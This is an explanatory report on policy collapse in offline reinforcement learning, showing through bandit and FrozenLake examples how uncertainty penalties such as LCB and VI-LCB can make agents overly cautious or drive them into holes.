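# Policy collapse in robust reinforcement learning: how uncertainty penalties make agents too cautious

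## What pessimism is for, and what policy collapse means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. Often the agent has little data about some actions, and a common safeguard, called pessimism or conservatism, is to lower their estimated value. This keeps the agent away from actions that look good only because they have barely been tested. If the safeguard is too strong, however, training produces an agent that avoids bold actions even when they would earn more reward, and that sometimes does nothing useful. In this report, policy collapse means this descent into excessive caution.

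### The basic terms

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example small enough to check by hand, with five squares in a column. The agent starts on one of the three middle squares and moves up or down one square at a time. The episode ends when it enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

This is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (up and down), a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with a reward received after t steps multiplied by γ^t.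 The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Take γ = 0.9. Moving down from the square just above the goal has a Q-value of 1. One square higher, moving down is worth 0.9, and one higher still 0.81. With γ = 0 only the last step would have any value. With γ = 1 the agent on the central square would have no reason to prefer down to up, because it could wander and still collect its reward later. The numbers hang together through the Bellman equation, which for the best possible policy reads

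Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. The "max" in it causes much of the trouble that pessimism is meant to cure.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns online tries actions and sees what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead receives a fixed set of transitions recorded by some other "behaviour policy", and must find the best policy it can without further contact with the environment (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The paper gives medicine as an example. Hospitals hold records of treatments and outcomes, but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

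To do better than the recorded doctors, a policy has to do something they did not do. The algorithm therefore has to estimate what would happen under actions and in states that the data cover thinly or not at all. Levine and colleagues show how mistakes can accumulate even in a favorable case, where every recorded state is labeled with the correct action. If the learner errs at rate ε on familiar states, the best possible bound on its mistakes in an episode of H steps still grows with H²ε. If it can also gather new states under its own policy and get correct labels for them, the bound falls to Hε. The offline bound is larger because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the learner goes on making mistakes.

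Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned model of the environment, which estimates what state will follow each action. The agent can plan with the model or train on rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps that the model generates. This is attractive when the agent has a fixed dataset, because imagined steps are easy to generate and hurt nobody, but they are only as accurate as the model.

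### Why the best-looking action is often an error

In another of Murphy's examples, state A offers two moves. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also pays 0 but leads to state B, which has many actions, each with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore a mistake. But if B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them once, the highest observed reward will be about 1.4 on average, which makes B look much better than it is.

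The expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. This is called maximisation bias or the optimizer's curse. An online agent misled by this bias goes left, receives lower rewards than it estimated and corrects its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction because it never collects those rewards. The Bellman equation then carries the inflated maximum at B back into the value of A, and from there into the value of every state that leads to A.

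Learned models can cause a similar error. A policy trained inside a model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high returns there that do not carry over to the real environment. *RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation this way. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a formal definition, under which a model is exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. They proved that this is essentially unavoidable with finitely many states and actions. Any set of policies rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction contains a pair that the model puts in the wrong order, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality, or either the model or the real environment gives every policy the same value.

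The amount of return a reversal can lose depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities (as a total variation distance), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A rough bound from the same work puts the worst reversal at 100δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and at 10,000δ when γ is 0.99. If δ = 0.01, the bound for γ = 0.9 is 1 out of a maximum return of 10. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 out of a maximum of 100, which makes the bound uninformative. Actual reversals may be much smaller. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared the returns of a policy for a simulated hopping robot under the learned model and under the true dynamics, and found them highly correlated when the imagined rollouts were short. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that misranked pairs exist but not that training will end up on one.

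### Three forms of pessimism

Pessimism answers both problems by making the unknown look worse than the estimates suggest. It comes in three main forms:

- An uncertainty penalty subtracts an amount λU(s,a) from the reward, where U estimates how uncertain the consequences of the action are and the penalty weight λ sets how much that counts.
- Worst-case planning gathers all the environment models that fit the data into an uncertainty set, and picks the policy that does best under the worst model in the set.
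- Value-based pessimism, as in conservative Q-learning, pushes down the Q-values of out-of-distribution actions, which are actions that the data do not cover in the given state.

The three are closely related. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) showed that one strict value-based rule, which takes the maximum in the Bellman equation only over actions found in the dataset, amounts to worst-case planning. In that worst case, any unseen action earns the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an unseen action has a value of −100, the lowest possible value. The paper treats the uncertainty penalty as a softer version of the same approach.

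Online algorithms often do the reverse and raise the value of uncertain actions, so that the agent tries them and learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that optimism drives the agent out of the region its data cover, while pessimism keeps it inside. The choice between them depends on whether the agent can collect more data. Steier (2025) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner cannot improve the coverage of the data it is given, so it has to protect itself against the gaps. Pessimism does this and guarantees that the learner will do about as well as any policy that the data cover properly. However, Ni and colleagues note that the same pressure that stops unsafe extrapolation also discourages actions that are rare in the data and might be very good.

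### Risky is different from unknown

U mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, like the roll of a die, which more data can't remove.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares two risk-averse agents in a driving example. A car has to reach a target cell on a grid. The short route crosses three hazard cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, roughly what three independent 10% risks would give. It still has a better average outcome than the long, safe detour. The dataset covers the ordinary cells well, but each hazard cell only k times. Both agents plan from these data and judge a route by the average of its worst outcomes (a measure called conditional value at risk). One uses a single best estimate of the crash probability.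 As long as the data contain no crash, that estimate is zero, and the agent drives across the hazards. The other uses a set of probabilities compatible with the data and takes the detour from the start.

Once k is large, the set has shrunk and the crash probability is known, so the hazard cells are now risky but well known. The second agent still takes the detour, now because the risk is real and its objective counts bad outcomes heavily. An agent that maximised plain expected reward would be right to take the shortcut at this point. A pessimistic agent will also avoid a side road that is perfectly safe but unknown because no recorded drive ever used it.

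Most penalties target uncertainty caused by a lack of data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes it as normal practice for conservative model-based methods to use only this epistemic uncertainty and to estimate it with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data or on random resamples of it. The models' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce.

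The total variance of an ensemble's predictions, though, contains both kinds of uncertainty. By the law of total variance, which *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves for this setting,

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. If both members of a two-model ensemble predict a reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the total variance is 4 and is entirely aleatoric. If one predicts −2 and the other +2, each with a standard deviation of 0, the total variance is still 4 but is entirely epistemic. A penalty on total variance is therefore the same in both cases.

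Methods differ in whether they penalise only uncertainty from gaps in the data or also randomness in the outcomes. Ni and colleagues measure only the spread of the ensemble members' mean predictions. The penalty in *MOPO* (2020), an early model-based method, uses the largest variance that any single member predicts, with the stated aim of capturing both kinds of uncertainty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the combined ensemble variance among the penalties it compares, and calls it surprisingly under-used. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) deliberately penalises both kinds, which makes sense for a designer who wants to avoid risky outcomes as well as gaps in the data.

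Whether an agent's caution fades with experience depends on which kind of uncertainty it penalizes. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that are averse to uncertainty about the environment's parameters. These agents tend to underestimate a policy's true value, by more when the aversion is stronger and by less as data accumulate. A penalty on chance does not fade this way, so the agent stays wary of an action whose rewards are noisy but high on average, however much data it collects.

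### What "collapse" means

Suppose an agent can stand still, for a reward of 0 with no uncertainty, or act, for a reward of 1 with uncertainty U = 0.5. With penalty weight λ, the penalised reward for acting is 1 − 0.5λ. At λ = 1 this is 0.5, so the agent acts. At λ = 3 it is −0.5, so the agent stands still. Policy collapse is when the learned policy becomes overly cautious or useless in this way because pessimism outweighs reward. Standing still is the correct solution to the penalised problem, so with longer training or a bigger network the agent will only find it more reliably. A remedy has to change the penalty weight, the uncertainty estimate, the data or the objective.

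"Policy collapse" has no settled meaning, and neither of the two definitions given here involves pessimism. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term for the gradual decline in performance of PPO, a standard training algorithm, when training goes on too long. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), where a simulated ant has to keep adapting to changes in friction, it means that return falls at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stays that low for at least 4 million steps.

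Low reward alone is little evidence of the cause. *Zero Collapse* (2026) trained agents in a simulated auction where the reward jumps abruptly with the bid. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved at first, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. The objective contained no penalty, although the result could be mistaken for excessive caution.

Excessive optimism can produce the same score. Ni and colleagues' method has no uncertainty penalty and cuts off imagined rollouts when the ensemble disagrees too much. When they used a strict cut-off, which made rollouts short, performance fell to near zero on 16 datasets. The estimated Q-values were far above what the policies earned. Comparing estimated with achieved returns is therefore a useful first test, since pessimism makes the estimates too low.

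Training divergence is a numerical failure in which value estimates or gradients become extreme, and the agent solves neither the penalised problem nor the unpenalised one. Murphy traces the danger to training a value estimate on a target that contains the estimate itself, which can become unstable when a neural network represents the values.

Loss of randomness is a separate problem. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly it spreads its choices. A policy that picks one of two options 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06, against 0.69 for a coin flip. In language model training, "entropy collapse" means that the policy becomes too deterministic too early and stops exploring (*Quantile Advantage Estimation*, 2025). *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a drop in entropy from 0.4 to below 0.05 among the early signs.

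Falling entropy can also be healthy, because a policy that has found the right action should take it nearly every time. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore distinguishes ordinary convergence from collapse, where entropy drops sharply while reward is still below what the policy could reach. A timid agent can have high or low entropy, since it may choose at random among ten harmless actions or repeat a single one every time. Collapse and timidity also need different fixes. When it detects a collapse, *Long-MDR* returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. If an agent stands still because λ is too high, a larger entropy bonus adds some random movement but leaves the penalty unchanged.

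## A bandit with an arm nobody tried

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. The name comes from slot machines, and the agent's actions are called "arms". Each pull of an arm gives a random reward and has no effect on later pulls. Ni and colleagues used a two-armed bandit to compare agents that penalise uncertainty with an agent that doesn't.

### The experiment

The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays 0. The dataset holds ten episodes of 100 pulls each, and all 1,000 pulls are of this arm rather than the second.

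Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of small neural networks on these data to predict the reward of each arm. The networks all predicted a reward of about 0.5 for the first arm. Their predictions for the second arm were scattered above and below 0.5, and the measured uncertainty (the standard deviation of the predictions) was about ten times larger.

They then trained agents on the predicted rewards minus a penalty λU, using various values of λ, and tested them on five bandits whose second arm actually paid with probability 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99. Each test lasted 100 pulls and was run 20 times. With a large enough λ, the agent pulled the first arm every time, whatever the second arm paid. With λ = 0, the agent tried the second arm for a while and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the second arm was worse, because of the wasted pulls,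 and clearly more when the second arm was better. At a payoff of 0.99, an agent that never leaves the first arm gives up 0.49 per pull, or 49 over the episode.

### The break-even weight

The penalty weight at which the agent gives up on the second arm follows from one inequality. Write r₁ and r₂ for the estimated rewards and U₁ and U₂ for the uncertainties. An agent that maximises penalised reward prefers the second arm as long as

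r₂ − λU₂ > r₁ − λU₁

If the second arm is the more uncertain one, this holds for every λ below the break-even weight

λ* = (r₂ − r₁) / (U₂ − U₁)

which is the difference in estimated reward divided by the difference in uncertainty. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for the second arm and 0.5 for the first, with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.02. Then λ* = 0.3 / 0.18, or about 1.67. At λ = 1 the second arm scores 0.6 against 0.48, so the agent pulls it. At λ = 2 it scores 0.4 against 0.46, and the agent never pulls it at all.

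The true payoff of the second arm does not appear in the formula. If nobody pulls that arm, the dataset is the same whether it pays 0.99 or 0.01, and so are the estimates and λ*. Even the 0.8 is only a guess from networks trained without any rewards from that arm. The break-even weight also depends on the scale of U. If the ensemble's disagreement doubled for both arms, λ* would halve, so a value of λ that works on one problem may be far too strong on another.

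When the estimate for the second arm is no higher than the estimate for the first, λ* is zero or negative, and any positive penalty rules the second arm out. An agent that knows nothing about the second arm starts in this position if it considers every payoff probability between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), because its estimate is then 0.5, the same as the first arm's payoff.

### What repeated play adds

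Such an agent has no reason to prefer the second arm if it gets only one pull, but with 100 pulls it has good reason to try that arm, because it can go back to the first if the second turns out worse.

Imagine that someone told the agent the second arm's payoff in advance. Half the time the payoff would be below 0.5, and the agent would stay with the first arm and earn 0.5 per pull. The other half of the time it would lie between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Knowing the better arm is therefore worth

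½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625

per pull, or 62.5 over the episode, against 50 for an agent that never tries the second arm.

In reality the agent can gain this knowledge only through trial pulls, but these sacrifice little reward. If the first trial pull gives a reward, the agent's estimate for the second arm rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent keeps pulling that arm. If it gives no reward, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent returns to the first arm. The two cases are equally likely, so a single trial raises the expected reward of every later pull to about 0.583. An agent that makes ten trial pulls and then commits to the arm with the higher estimate earns about 60.2 over the episode on average. It misses 2.3 of the 12.5 that full knowledge would have added.

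The table shows the expected reward over 100 pulls under this ten-pull rule for each of the five payoffs that Ni and colleagues tested. These are calculated values, not the measured scores of the paper's agent, which learned its own way of exploring.

| True payoff of the second arm | Never tries it | Ten trial pulls, then commits | Knows the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 | 50 |
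| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 | 99 |

The largest possible loss from trying the second arm is 4.9 and the largest possible gain is 49, because the agent can stop pulling a bad arm after the trial but keep pulling a good one for the rest of the episode. An uncertainty penalty doesn't account for this difference. It subtracts the same amount from every pull of the second arm and adds nothing for what the agent would learn from it.

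### An agent that averages over possible worlds

The unpenalised agent in the experiment is a Bayesian one. Its objective is

maximise over π: E[ J(π, m) ], with m drawn from P(m | D)

Here m is a possible environment, P(m | D) is its probability given the dataset D, and J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π in that environment. A worst-case method would replace the average in this formula with the minimum over all possible environments. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, and the averaging objective is "ambiguity-neutral" because it neither rewards nor penalizes actions for ambiguity.

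The agent needs a memory to use what it learns. The state in a bandit never changes, so a policy that depends only on the current state chooses the hundredth pull the same way as the first. Ni and colleagues therefore used a recurrent neural network, which let their agent use every action and reward so far in the episode.

This memory is useful because the algorithm picks one member of the ensemble at random at the start of each imagined episode and keeps it until the end. The second arm gives high rewards in some episodes and low rewards in others, and the agent can't directly see which kind of episode it is in. It gets the most reward by trying the arm early and remembering the result. If the algorithm picked a new member for every pull, early rewards would not help predict later ones, and the agent would have no reason to test the arm.

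What such a policy learns to approximate is Bayes' rule, which Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

P(m | D, h) ∝ P(m | D) · P(h | m, D)

where h is the history so far. The agent begins with the beliefs that the dataset supports and shifts them towards the environments that best explain what it has seen since. Exploring is worthwhile when the expected benefit of settling the question is greater than the expected cost of the trial.

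This works only if the ensemble's predictions fairly represent the possible payoffs. The networks had no data on the second arm, so the spread of their predictions came from their random starting weights and the way they extrapolate. If every network had predicted a payoff well below 0.5, the agent would have learned to avoid the arm even without a penalty. A bandit also has no dynamics, so this example doesn't test the effect of errors in a dynamics model. On the same paper's simulated walking robots, a small penalty did nearly as well as none.

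### The case for pessimism

Pessimism does much better when the dataset contains many pulls of the best arm. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where picking the arm with the highest average reward goes wrong. One arm has a mean reward of 1 and the other a mean of 0, both with random noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains one pull of the bad arm, and the rest are of the good arm. The agent picks the bad arm whenever its one reward is higher than the good arm's average. With many pulls of the good arm, this happens about 16% of the time, and collecting more does not help.

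The lower confidence bound rule, or LCB, gives each arm the score

average reward − √( 2 ln(4A/δ) / N )

where A is the number of arms, N is how often the arm appears in the data, and δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. This is an uncertainty penalty with U = 1/√N and a weight set by δ. Take δ = 0.1, with 999 pulls of the good arm and one of the bad arm. The penalties are about 0.09 and 2.96. The bad arm now wins only if its single reward was above roughly 3.9, which happens less than once in 10,000 datasets.

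Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let n be the total number of pulls in the dataset, and let C* be 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data. If n is at least 8C* ln(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen arm's mean reward falls short of the best arm's by at most

4 √( C* ln(4A/δ) / n )

With two arms, 10,000 pulls and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.12 if the best arm supplies half the data and 0.84 if it supplies 1%. The agent doesn't need to know C* to get the benefit. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) reviews earlier results showing that LCB is close to the best possible rule in the worst case for a wide range of C*. The exceptions are datasets where the best arm accounts for more than half of the pulls and playing the most-played arm does very well.

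All this assumes that the best arm is in the data. If nobody tried it, its share of the data is zero, so C* and the bound are both infinite, however many times the other arms were pulled. In the two-armed bandit of Ni and colleagues, the same 1,000 pulls have C* = 1, the best possible value, if the second arm is worse, and C* = ∞ if it is better. The agent cannot tell from the data which is true.

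The weaker guarantee, that the agent does about as well as any policy the data cover properly, still holds. Here the only such policy is to always pull the first arm, so an agent that never tries the second arm fully meets the guarantee.

LCB is not the only cause of the gap. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call coverage of one optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption under which an offline learner can accurately learn the best achievable value. When coverage fails completely, no method can reliably improve on the data without further assumptions, as Steier points out. Unlike LCB, the Bayesian agent has a prior over the untried arm and can keep learning during the test.

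### Comparing the two by coverage

Ni and colleagues proved a theorem about when these additions help. It uses a broader measure of coverage than C*. For a policy and a candidate model, they divide the model's average squared error on the actions the policy chooses by its average squared error on the actions in the data. A high ratio means the policy relies on parts of the model that the data barely test.

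The robust-coverage ratio is the highest value of this ratio over all candidate models. A model that is right about the first arm but wrong about the second has no error on the data, so its ratio is infinite for any policy that pulls the second arm. This one model makes the robust-coverage ratio infinite too. The Bayesian-coverage ratio averages the errors over all models before dividing. It stays finite as long as some models with positive probability are even slightly wrong about the data, and it is never higher than the robust-coverage ratio over the same models.

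The theorem holds for discount factors above ½. It establishes that there are datasets and sets of models for which, with positive probability, the Bayesian policy's return exceeds that of the worst-case policy by more than

K · √( ln(M/δ₀) / |D| ) · ( √C_robust − √C_Bayes )

M is the number of candidate models, |D| is the size of the dataset, δ₀ is the probability that the result holds, and K depends on the size of the rewards and the discount factor. C_robust is the robust ratio of the worst-case policy. C_Bayes is the higher of the Bayesian ratios for the ideal policy and the Bayesian policy. The guaranteed advantage therefore grows as coverage for the worst-case policy gets poorer, and shrinks as the dataset gets larger.

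The proof uses a bandit much like the one in the experiment. The second arm's mean reward is slightly above or slightly below 0.5, and the data contain some pulls of it, but too few to tell which. The experiment is the limiting case with no pulls, where the robust ratio is infinite.

This result shows that such datasets exist, but not how common they are. The bound for the Bayesian policy depends not only on how well the data cover what the ideal policy does, but also on how well they cover what the Bayesian policy itself does, including its exploration. Ni and colleagues call this the "price of Bayesianism".

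### Two arms are a hard case for pessimism

Pessimism looks worse in a two-armed bandit than it usually is. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared three ways to choose an arm from fixed data: pick the one with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), the highest average, or the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which favours uncertain arms. All three were nearly optimal in the worst case over all bandits with given numbers of pulls, so by that standard there is no reason to be pessimistic.

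The rules behave very differently on individual bandits. LCB does well if at least one good arm has many pulls. UCB does well if there is a good arm and every worse arm has many pulls, which is a much stricter condition. But if the data cover only bad arms, LCB picks a bad arm and UCB picks a good one.

Xiao and colleagues then asked how often each rule has the advantage. They supposed that m out of k arms, chosen at random, have a huge number of pulls and the others have one each. LCB then has the smaller bound on its loss with probability at least 1 − 1/B, where B is the number of ways to choose m arms out of k. This minimum probability is ½ for two arms with one well sampled, and 99.6% for ten arms with five well sampled. So the two-armed example proves that pessimism can fail badly, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens when there are many actions. Real datasets are also rarely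 random in this way, since people tend to record the actions they already think are good.

To justify pessimism, Xiao and colleagues proposed a different standard, which weighs the loss on each bandit against how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value there. LCB does well by this standard. But the standard gives little weight to a large loss when the best arm has hardly any data, as with the untried arm.

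### How many pulls are left

Xiao and colleagues' comparison applies to an agent that chooses once and never learns again. Sentenac and colleagues studied an agent that starts with a dataset and then gets some number of real pulls. They measured its losses relative to the best arm and to the logging policy, which produced the data and is often the policy already in use.

With only one pull left, UCB will use it on an untried arm, even if good, familiar arms are available. LCB has the opposite problem, because further pulls of a familiar arm make the agent more certain about that arm but leave the untried arm's lower bound unchanged. If the familiar arm keeps giving good rewards, the agent can make a million pulls without trying the other one.

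A less optimistic prior shows why the number of pulls matters. Suppose the second arm's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. Its average is 0.4, so each trial pull yields 0.1 less on average than the first arm. Knowing which arm is better raises the expected payoff to about 0.556 per pull, a gain of 0.056. Ten trial pulls lose 1 in total on average, and recovering that takes at least 18 more pulls. An agent with only 15 pulls left should not make the ten trial pulls.

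Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm that balances the two rules, relying more on LCB in early rounds and acting more like UCB as more rounds are played. They proved that it does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point. Its early caution matters to anyone replacing a system that already works. In the two-armed bandit, a pessimistic agent never does worse in expectation than the logging policy, but an exploring agent might do worse for a while.

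Ni, Jain and colleagues propose more generally, in a position paper, that when a policy will go on learning after deployment, offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting point that can still improve. Such a policy needs memory, enough exploration to still try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself when a trial goes badly. They worry most that later training may not repair excessive caution. They cite evidence from language models that reinforcement learning often strengthens behaviour the model already shows and rarely produces new behaviour. An action that offline training has pushed to almost zero probability may then never come back.

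One objection is that estimates for untried actions are unreliable, so removing the pessimism brings back the overestimation it was meant to prevent. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept that overestimation remains a major difficulty and that moderate conservatism may still be necessary. Another objection is that exploration should be left to the online stage, which they find reasonable when online experience is plentiful, but not when it is scarce or expensive. The evidence for their proposal is still limited. They acknowledge that work on adaptability has mostly used bandit-like problems or modified versions of existing tasks, and that standard benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves over several episodes.

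Exploring is also low-risk in the bandit, because a wasted pull loses at most 0.5 in expected reward and the agent can return to the first arm immediately. A doctor who tries an unknown treatment may not be able to undo the result, so even a short trial could do lasting harm.

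## A slippery grid world where small penalties add up

In a bandit, the agent stops choosing an uncertain arm when the penalty on a single pull exceeds the arm's estimated advantage. When a reward is several moves away, the agent incurs a penalty on every move, and these small penalties can add up to more than the reward. *Position* (Zighem and Vie, 2026) reports a case where a large penalty weight made an agent perform worse than one that moves at random.

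The test problem is FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid of slippery ice. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, at least six moves away. Four squares are holes. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and falling into a hole earns −1, and either one ends the episode. Every other move earns 0. On each move the agent has a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square.

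### How VI-LCB works

The algorithm in this case is VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, introduced it to extend the LCB rule from bandits to problems with many states. Zighem and Vie's version has four steps:

1. For each state s and action a, count how often the pair appears in the dataset, N(s,a), and how often each next state followed. These frequencies and the average rewards form the estimated model.
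2. Compute a penalty b(s,a) = c · √( ln(|S||A|/δ) / N(s,a) ), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and c is the penalty weight.
3. Update Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] again and again until the values settle. The expectation comes from the estimated model, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest Q-value.

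A state that ends the episode has a V of 0. A pair that never appears in the data gets the lowest possible value, −r/(1−γ), where r is the size of the largest reward observed.

Step 3 passes each penalty backwards, so a poorly recorded move near the goal lowers the value of every square that leads to it. Penalties also accumulate in the guarantee for this kind of algorithm. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proved that if the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy loses at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Gaps in the data elsewhere do not affect this bound, but it permits a large loss when the penalties on the best path are large.

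### The sweep

Zighem and Vie collected between 8 and 2,048 moves from an agent that acted at random, and ran VI-LCB on them with c set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2. On ordinary grid worlds without slipping, the policy stayed optimal at every value of c. On FrozenLake, the data contained only a handful of moves into the goal. A large c suppressed them, and the resulting policy scored below a random one. The best value of c there was 0.1.

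They ran this sweep to tune VI-LCB as a baseline for their own neural network, and they do not report the score for each c. The sweep therefore shows the direction of the effect on one small problem, but not the value of c at which the decline begins.

### A six-move route

An invented example shows how the penalties accumulate. A route takes six moves, and the last one pays 1 with probability 0.7. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent can also stop at no cost, for a value of 0. Without penalties, the route is worth

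0.7 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.666

If each move carries the same penalty b, the total penalty is

b × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁵) ≈ 5.85b

The agent therefore abandons the route when b exceeds 0.666 / 5.85, or about 0.114. For a single move with the same payoff, the limit would be 0.7.

Suppose there are 16 states and 4 actions, as in FrozenLake, with δ = 0.1 and 50 records of each move. The penalty is about 0.36c. At c = 0.3, the penalty is 0.108 and the route still has a value of about 0.03. At c = 0.5, the penalty is 0.18, the route's value falls to about −0.39, and the agent stops. The estimated chance of success is 70% in both cases.

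Longer routes are more fragile because they collect more penalties and because discounting shrinks the reward at the end. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed, with c = 0.3.

| Moves in the route | Largest penalty per move the route survives | Records of each move needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.231 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.114 | 45 |
| 12 | 0.055 | 192 |
| 24 | 0.026 | 866 |

Doubling the length more than quadruples the records needed for each move, because the penalty shrinks only with the square root of the count.

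Real datasets also spread their records unevenly. FrozenLake has three shortest routes, and a random walker follows one of them straight to the goal about once in 1,400 episodes. It can also get there by a detour, but it usually falls into a hole first. The squares near the start therefore have many records, while those near the goal have very few. Suppose the first five moves of the route have 500 records each and the last has two. If both of those were successful, the estimated value is now 0.95. At c = 0.5 the penalties still total 1.13, three quarters of it from the last move, so the agent gives up the route.

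Because the reward is sparse, the agent gets all of it on the last move or none at all, and nothing along the way offsets the penalties. If each move instead earned a sixth of the reward, the agent could collect the reward for the early, well-recorded moves and stop before the uncertain end.

### Why falling into a hole can look best

FrozenLake offers no free way to stop. The agent has to keep moving until it reaches the goal or a hole, and VI-LCB penalises every one of those moves. Suppose the penalty is b everywhere. An agent that wanders on the ice forever has a penalised value of

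−b − γb − γ²b − … = −b / (1 − γ)

An agent next to a hole can step in for a penalised value of −1 − b, and nothing follows. Falling in is better than wandering when

b > (1 − γ) / γ

With γ = 0.99, this is any penalty above about 0.01.

The planner can even choose a hole over the route to the goal. This happens in the six-move example, with 50 records of each move, if a hole one move away replaces the free stop. At c = 1 the penalty is 0.36, which makes the route worth −1.44, the hole −1.36 and endless wandering −36.

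This happens because episodes can end. If they all went on forever, subtracting the same b from the reward for every move would lower every policy's value by b/(1 − γ) and leave their ranking unchanged. But a policy that ends the episode sooner is penalized on fewer moves, so the penalty gives the agent an incentive to finish early.

Zighem and Vie attribute the poor result to the suppressed goal moves and do not make this argument, but their scores are consistent with it. A random walker on FrozenLake nearly always ends in a hole, so its expected return is negative. Caution alone would not produce a score below random, because an agent that merely stayed on the ice would do better. A policy that scores below random, as theirs did, has to reach the holes about as fast as random moves do, or faster.

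The argument also suggests why the uncertainty penalty did no harm in the ordinary grid worlds. Each move there has a reward of -1, reaching the goal has a reward of +10, and an episode can end only at the goal. A penalty that accumulates with each move gives the agent another reason to go there.

Mishandling time limits could create further exits. Ni and colleagues distinguish termination, after which all future rewards are zero, from truncation, where a time limit cuts off an episode that could have continued. If a planner treats truncation as termination, any square where a recorded episode ran out of time can look like a way to avoid all further penalties.

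### Staying where the data are

With unequal penalties, an agent can also collapse into staying on familiar squares. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes found this in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), on a 5×5 grid where the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The only reward is 1, for reaching the goal. One algorithm they tested subtracts κ/√N(s,a) from the reward, where κ is the penalty weight.

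At κ = 0.002 or less, the penalty made almost no difference. At 0.003, the algorithm was among the best on average, although it still produced some very bad policies from small datasets. At 0.004 or more, the agent kept away from the goal. An algorithm that planned against worst-case transitions behaved similarly, staying in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful. Laroche and colleagues explain that the data clearly showed a reward of 0 for staying there, while the risks in the squares near the goal were largely unknown.

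The useful range of κ was therefore very narrow and could not be found from the theory. The formula behind the method would have set κ to about 100, more than 30,000 times the value that worked. Even with 10,000 records of a move, the penalty would have been 1, equal to the full reward for reaching the goal.

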